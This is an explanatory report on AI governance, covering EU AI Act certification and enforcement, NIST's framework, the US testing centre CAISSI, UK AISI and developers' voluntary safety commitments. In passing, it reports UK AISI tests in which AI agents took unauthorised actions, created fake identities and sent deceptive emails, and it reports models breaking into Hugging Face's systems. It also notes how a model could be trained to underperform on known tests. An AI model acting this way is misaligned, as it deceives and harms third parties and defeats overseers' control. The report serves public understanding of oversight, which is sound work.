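| Biometrics, if the maker fully applies harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
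| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the maker applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Harmonised standards are technical specifications from European standards organisations, and a maker that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The standards are late, and until they arrive, makers of face recognition systems must use an outside certifier. After that, these makers will be able to certify their own systems.

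Makers of some products can also avoid outside certification by following standards. They keep this option when they add AI to such a product, but the standards they follow must then cover the AI requirements too.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical file, then monitors the quality system. It can ask for the training data, run its own tests and, if those are not enough, examine the trained model.

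In each member state, a notifying authority decides which organisations may become notified bodies, monitors them and can suspend them. A notified body must be independent of a system's maker and the maker's competitors, and it may not advise on the systems it certifies. Since July 2026, applicants have had to specify the types of AI they want to assess, so a body with expertise in tabular data is not automatically allowed to certify systems that process images. Certifiers of medical devices and other listed products can assess the AI in those products under their existing authorisation if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but these certifiers must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

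The maker normally chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its system, which gives that body a reason to please the maker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the omnibus, changes this for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need outside certification. The maker applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body performs badly. The maker still pays, but a notified body that wants more work has to satisfy the Commission. National authorities could assign notified bodies in the same way, though they would need staff to do it.

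### What national authorities can demand and order

Market surveillance authorities are the national agencies that check products already on sale. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers, which include remote monitoring and access to a maker's documents, data sets and, only when other ways of checking are not enough, source code. If a system breaks the rules and endangers people's safety or rights, they can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Other states must follow a national restriction unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, so action by one authority can remove a hiring tool from the whole EU market.

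Fines are a weaker threat. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is usually the same as for general-purpose models, but for a small company it is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A small maker with a turnover of 10 million euros therefore risks at most 3 percent of that, or 300,000 euros.

The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the maker of a hiring tool if that company or another in its group also developed the general-purpose model the tool runs on. OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for a hiring tool built on its own model, while a start-up that builds one on OpenAI's model answers to a national authority. National authorities still supervise the employers that buy either tool.

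Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, and requires states to give them adequate money, staff and equipment. It does not give the heads of these authorities a fixed term or protect them from dismissal. In Hungary, the market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation. A minister responsible for helping businesses grow has a reason to enforce the Act leniently, and belongs to the government that may be buying the systems.

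Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, provide a partial check on these authorities. Under Article 77 they can obtain the documents that the Act requires if they need them for their work. If they cannot tell from the documents whether a system has violated rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The authority must also tell them when a maker reports an incident involving fundamental rights.

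The omnibus routes these requests through market surveillance authorities. An equality body investigating the hiring tool asks the authority for the file, and the authority must, if necessary, get it from the maker "without undue delay". One office can handle requests more consistently, but a slow authority can now hold up a rights body too. Rights bodies keep any power other laws give them to question companies directly.

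Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority without showing that they were personally harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Discrimination law is likely to be more useful to an applicant who wants compensation.

### How many states are ready

Member states had to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. That September, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, with about 15 authorities, was one of the few states that were fully ready. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a contact point on the Commission's list, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission's page marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision.

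In the most recent full count, which the Future of Life Institute updated on 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve, including France and Germany, had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had none of these. This count and the Commission's list measure different things. Finland and Hungary, for instance, had designated their authorities but had no contact point on the list. All 27 states had named their fundamental-rights bodies, which was easier because those bodies already existed.

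Even the count of nine may be too high. The institute includes Denmark because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and had no way to file complaints. Both sources could be right if the Danish law does not cover the rules on chatbots and manipulated images, which began to apply in August 2026.

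National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), enforcement can start only where a state has set up its authority. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against states that fail to name one. For now, the authorities can enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes differences in structure and limited capacity that could make enforcement inconsistent.

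### Why legislators postponed the duties

The omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement does not cover the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but these articles apply only to high-risk systems. The rules that define high-risk systems are also postponed, so in practice the articles cannot apply until those rules do.

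In the regulation's recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the present dates, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will not come sooner if the standards are ready early. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

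The omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers makers of systems designed for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and the makers lack adequate safeguards.

The case for delay is reasonable for a small company that has to certify itself, since without standards it would have to guess how much testing is enough. But standards are not a legal precondition, and a company can measure its tool's errors and document its data without them. The second reason, that states missed their own deadline, is harder to defend, because the delay gave companies more time while the people the systems are used to assess wait longer for protections.

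The delay also lets more systems qualify for a lasting exemption. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. If the company sells its first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without ever doing a conformity assessment. Software companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but the exemption gives them a reason to put off redesigning a biased tool to make it fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

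### A study of 480 AI incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether duties of this kind lead to accountability once a system is in use. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. They then searched these for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework, using keywords and the database's own labels.

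In 77.1 percent of the 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale. They found no sign of a report to the authorities in 82.9 percent of the incidents serious enough to call for one. Operators recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 percent of cases, but mostly after harm had occurred and outsiders had pressured them. Internal monitoring detected only 24 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5 percent of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest.

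These figures do not measure violations of the AI Act, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply when the incidents happened and the sample includes incidents outside the EU. News reports may also omit monitoring that took place. The comparison between internal and external detection is partly circular, because how an incident came to light was one of the criteria for judging whether the operator had monitored the system. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with internal monitoring may simply be better run, and that the database probably misses faults that companies find and fix quietly.

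The study is better evidence about who exposes failures that become public. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed 95 percent of these incidents, which suggests that authorities should take outside complaints seriously and not rely on makers' reports. Repeating the study after 2027 might not show whether the Act has helped, because makers will send their incident reports to authorities that have no general duty to publish them. To find out, researchers would need access to the reports.

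## NIST's voluntary framework and the US testing centre

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act. Its general guidance on AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department that cannot fine a company or stop a product. NIST has written a framework for managing AI risks and houses the government's testing centre for frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies choose whether to use the framework and whether to let the centre test their models.

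### A hospital works through the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to one AI system at a time. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes measuring as choosing methods, metrics and tests, and managing as setting priorities among risks, responding to them and recovering from them.

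Suppose a hospital group wants to buy software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It could use the framework like this:

1. Govern: the hospital makes an executive responsible for decisions about AI risk, lists all the AI systems it uses, and plans what staff will do if a supplier's software fails.
2. Map: it records what the sepsis software is for, which patients it will affect and what it cannot do. It also decides how much risk to accept, and settles on at most 5 missed cases in every 100.
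3. Measure: it runs the software on past patient records. The software misses 4 cases in 100 overall, but 9 in 100 among patients over 80.
4. Manage: it decides what to do about the older patients. It could reject the software, ask the supplier to improve it, or use it only for younger patients while nurses continue to check the others themselves.

Nobody outside the hospital checks any of this. NIST does not inspect users of the framework, approve their results or issue certificates, and there is no penalty for doing the work badly. The framework also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Where no law or professional guideline applies, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. After seeing the results for older patients, the hospital could raise its limit from 5 missed cases to 10, write down a reason, and still be following the framework. It could also skip parts of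 the framework, because NIST lets users select the categories that suit their resources and says the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

NIST recommends that the people who verify a model be separate from those who build or use it, and that organisations collect feedback from outsiders. But the verifiers can still work for the same employer, and management decides what to do with the feedback. NIST also encourages the framework's users to judge whether it has helped them, and in 2023 it left its own evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

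This flexibility makes sense because a sepsis warning and a film recommendation need different limits on errors, and because experts, as NIST acknowledges, do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Flexible guidance is also easier to extend. Dhiman notes that NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions. But an organisation can hardly break a framework that lets it set its own limits, so an overseer would need more specific rules to enforce.

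### How voluntary guidance gains force

Others can attach consequences to NIST's guidance. A hospital, for example, could require its supplier by contract to follow the framework, and claim damages if the supplier skipped the promised tests. The contract would need to specify the tests and the acceptable error rates to be enforceable, because the framework does not specify them.

Governments can do the same when they buy AI. Dhiman finds that US agencies increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline in procurement. NIST also lists an agreement under which its testing centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before buying it for a federal platform called USAi. Developers that do not want federal customers can ignore such requirements.

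The framework could also affect lawsuits. A patient who sues the hospital for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and her lawyers could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful hospital does. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Whether the hospital followed the framework would therefore not decide the case by itself.

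Regulators sometimes use voluntary guidance in a similar way. Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) points to NIST's earlier voluntary cybersecurity framework. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission wrote that that framework's core functions corresponded to failings it had alleged in enforcement cases. Companies could reasonably infer that following the guidance would lower their risk of prosecution.

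A statute can give guidance more definite force. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company accused of a breach had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The company had to prove this, so using the defence meant letting outsiders examine its work. That would have been a real check, although a company that had set itself a lenient limit could still have argued that it complied.

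Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, according to Dhiman. President Trump had already rescinded the 2023 executive order that promoted the framework in January 2025. The framework remains in use because it never depended on either measure, but NIST cannot stop a legislature or a president from withdrawing the force they have given it.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, gives outsiders a larger role. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and can issue a certificate, typically valid for three years, with a further audit every year.

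If the hospital applied for a certificate, auditors would check that it had a procedure for assessing risks and followed it. They would not certify that the sepsis software was safe, because the standard covers the organisation's processes and does not define unacceptable risk, which depends on laws, contracts and circumstances. A developer could hold a valid certificate and release a dangerous model if it had followed its own procedures.

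Certification still provides more oversight than NIST's framework, because an auditor can find that a company does not follow its own policy, and a company that loses its certificate may lose customers who require one. But the company normally chooses and pays its auditor, as manufacturers usually do with notified bodies in the EU. The company can also go without a certificate unless a customer or a law requires one.

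### What CAISSI tests

CAISSI examines the models themselves. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

Under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US testing centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour, and writes guidance on testing.

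CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping ensure US dominance of international standards. These duties could conflict with its testing. If it published evidence that an American model was dangerous, the EU's AI Office could use that evidence against the model's developer.

A test from July 2026 shows what the centre can contribute. The centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in TLO, a simulated attack on a company's network. NIST (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Four models whose developers keep the weights private had already done so, and the most capable of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended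 networks by itself if told to and given initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and deliberately included a route for the attacker.

American developers submit their models for testing by agreement. The centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, testing for offensive hacking and help with weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). TRAINS, a group of experts from several agencies, runs national security tests under the centre's supervision. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any restrictions it might impose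 after a bad result.

No law obliges developers or government agencies to act on the centre's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But when the Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, blocked two Anthropic models, the centre's tests apparently had little influence on the decision. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can change them without asking Congress.

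### CAISSI from April to November 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him the same month. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

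On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, who would use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

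BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the order with a draft from May. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials whom the three agencies must consult. The order does not mention the testing centre, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

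The order thus put security agencies in charge of a review that the centre had the experience to run. These agencies have relevant skills and can handle secret information, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order also selects models by their hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model for review.

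A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

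The centre soon published assessments of Chinese models, but not American ones. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Since then, the centre has published on another Chinese model and on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, invites comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using AI.

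*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, therefore goes too far when it reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". However, none of the items NIST lists for the centre since June is an assessment of an American model. The centre's assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. A letter from Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) cites reports that these assessments no longer cover propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study both.

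Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still did not have one in November.

### The unpublished review framework

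The agencies finished the voluntary review scheme by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. The White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on 4 August, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the scheme. The administration did not plan to publish it.

Most public information about the scheme comes from unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies will run the review. The scheme appears not to cover models with downloadable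 weights, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

The most far-reaching of the reported provisions is that, during the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. This would restrict internal use before release, which the EU AI Act may not cover. But a developer that objects can decline the whole review.

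Keeping some of the scheme secret may be justified. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model or to the duties of participating companies. Without that information, a company that missed the briefing cannot tell whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot check whether a participant has kept its commitments.

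Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out a formal licence, but if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, smaller companies may feel they have to join a scheme whose rules they have never seen.

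### A new name and a new reporting line

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that in late September the president ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre became CAISSI, but the new name gave it no new powers.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre, so the White House may have had a role in running it since spring.

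On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the change.

### How the British institute compares

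UK AISI also lacks the power to regulate developers, but it is much larger than CAISSI and seems to have more influence.

Published budget figures for CAISSI differ because only some include a loan. The Associated Press gives 10 million dollars a year, which is the amount Congress allocates. Transformer gives about 15 million for 2026, which includes half of a 10 million dollar loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of roughly 80 million dollars. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding, which implies a little under 90 million.

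| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 million dollars a year, plus 5 million a year from a two-year loan | Roughly 80 to 90 million dollars a year |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication since June 2026 | Chinese models and general guidance | Includes incidents involving American models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

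Developers' own documents suggest that the British testers have found more vulnerabilities than their US counterparts. Transformer found that OpenAI's publication on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately or under terms that prevented the companies from crediting it. Outsiders cannot tell, since the centre's assessments of these models are not public.

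UK AISI has also been open about its own failures, including nineteen unauthorised actions by AI agents in its July tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for seventeen and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, and that the agents created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Publishing such a mistake makes the institute easier to trust, but it was also investigating itself. Aviation avoids this problem by giving crash investigations to a separate board.

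The British institute is hardly independent of politicians, since it belongs to a government department and ministers can change its budget or priorities. Its advantage over CAISI is that the British government has so far funded it, listened to it and let it publish.

### Whether closeness to the White House helps

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports this argument. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the outcome, while the people who had tested the technology had little say. The centre has no legal powers, so it depends on powerful people listening to it. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence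 and perhaps more money.

Britain seems to offer a precedent for linking an AI testing institute to the rest of government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Similar ties might help in the United States if they help in Britain.

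But Leung is an adviser who can take the institute's findings to the prime minister, whereas under the reported American plan, White House officials would supervise the people who produce the findings. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could then alter or tone down results to please the technology industry. Officials could also leave an unwelcome report unpublished. Kratsios and Cairncross have a reason to prefer favourable results for American models, because they work for an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI.

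Moving the centre back under the Commerce Department's sole control would not solve this problem. Lutnick also serves the president, and his department exists to promote economic growth. The centre was already under Commerce when the White House removed Burns and when officials told it to stop publishing. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, but the president would control that one too.

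A duty to publish would help more than a new reporting line. Congress could require the centre to send every assessment to the relevant committees and to publish it after a fixed period, with dangerous technical details removed. White House officials could still see the results first, but they could not legally suppress them. Congress is considering bills that would establish the centre in statute, and one would raise its funding to $20 million. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a larger version that would cost up to $84 million, about as much as UK AISI. With more money and a duty to publish, the centre could warn the public about a dangerous model, but the developer could still release it.

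## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. US oversight of frontier models has relied on such promises since July 2023, when the White House obtained the first set from leading developers. Governments obtained more at the May 2024 Seoul summit, and in September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which list the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

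Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. For example, a developer might promise to add certain safeguards before release if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer writes the rule, runs the tests, decides whether the results trigger the safeguards, and can change the rule by posting a new version. If the developer breaks the rule, it mainly risks its reputation, and outsiders may never find out. A developer can also stop keeping a promise it made to a government, though it can't rewrite that promise by itself.

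### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers probe their models for flaws, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect model weights from theft, and reward people who report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concerned labelling AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

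The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could sign without having any models that it covered. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments were not withdrawn when President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody was monitoring them because the White House had never set up a way to do so.

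In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. More companies joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve had published a framework by December 2025. The Seoul commitments have had more lasting effects than those of 2023, because legislators in Europe and California later wrote safety frameworks into law.

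### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

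The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent. Companies did best on commitments that were easy to keep or helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

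Protection of model weights scored lowest, and eleven companies got zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure fits the company scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, for 8 of 48 possible points, or about 17 percent.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Other scores are too generous. Labelling of AI-generated content averaged 92 percent partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undercut it. The study cannot show whether the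 commitments changed what companies did, since many might have tested their models anyway. To make future assessments easier, the paper recommends that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere's lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for every criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent against 20. So companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

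The wording of the frameworks also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken one. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. None scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk is acceptable. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores are also limited because SaferAI developed the benchmark itself and scoring involves judgement. The study covers what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a company with a vague framework could still have careful engineers, or the reverse.

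The newest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. DeepSeek and Mistral AI each got an F for their safety frameworks, though Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, even though it had weakened its framework by almost entirely dropping its pledge to pause more than three months before the experts' evidence cutoff of 3 June.

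### How companies weaken their own promises

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for that change. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies, because the framework was for severe harms.

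A sensible argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry. If one developer cuts its safeguards, a second can cut its own to just above that level, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

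Google changed its AI principles in February 2025, removing a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. All three companies cited real concerns, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date, but outsiders cannot easily tell a justified update from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification, and note that a log of changes, with reasons, would help readers judge them.

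A company can also neglect its promises without withdrawing them. OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments, yet its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. Company emails seen by the newspaper show that executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

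### The White House Accord

The Accord followed that break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was its main architect, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it and helped shape the text, as did administration officials. The companies signed the Accord on 29 September, about a week after the dinner.

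The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems.
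2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

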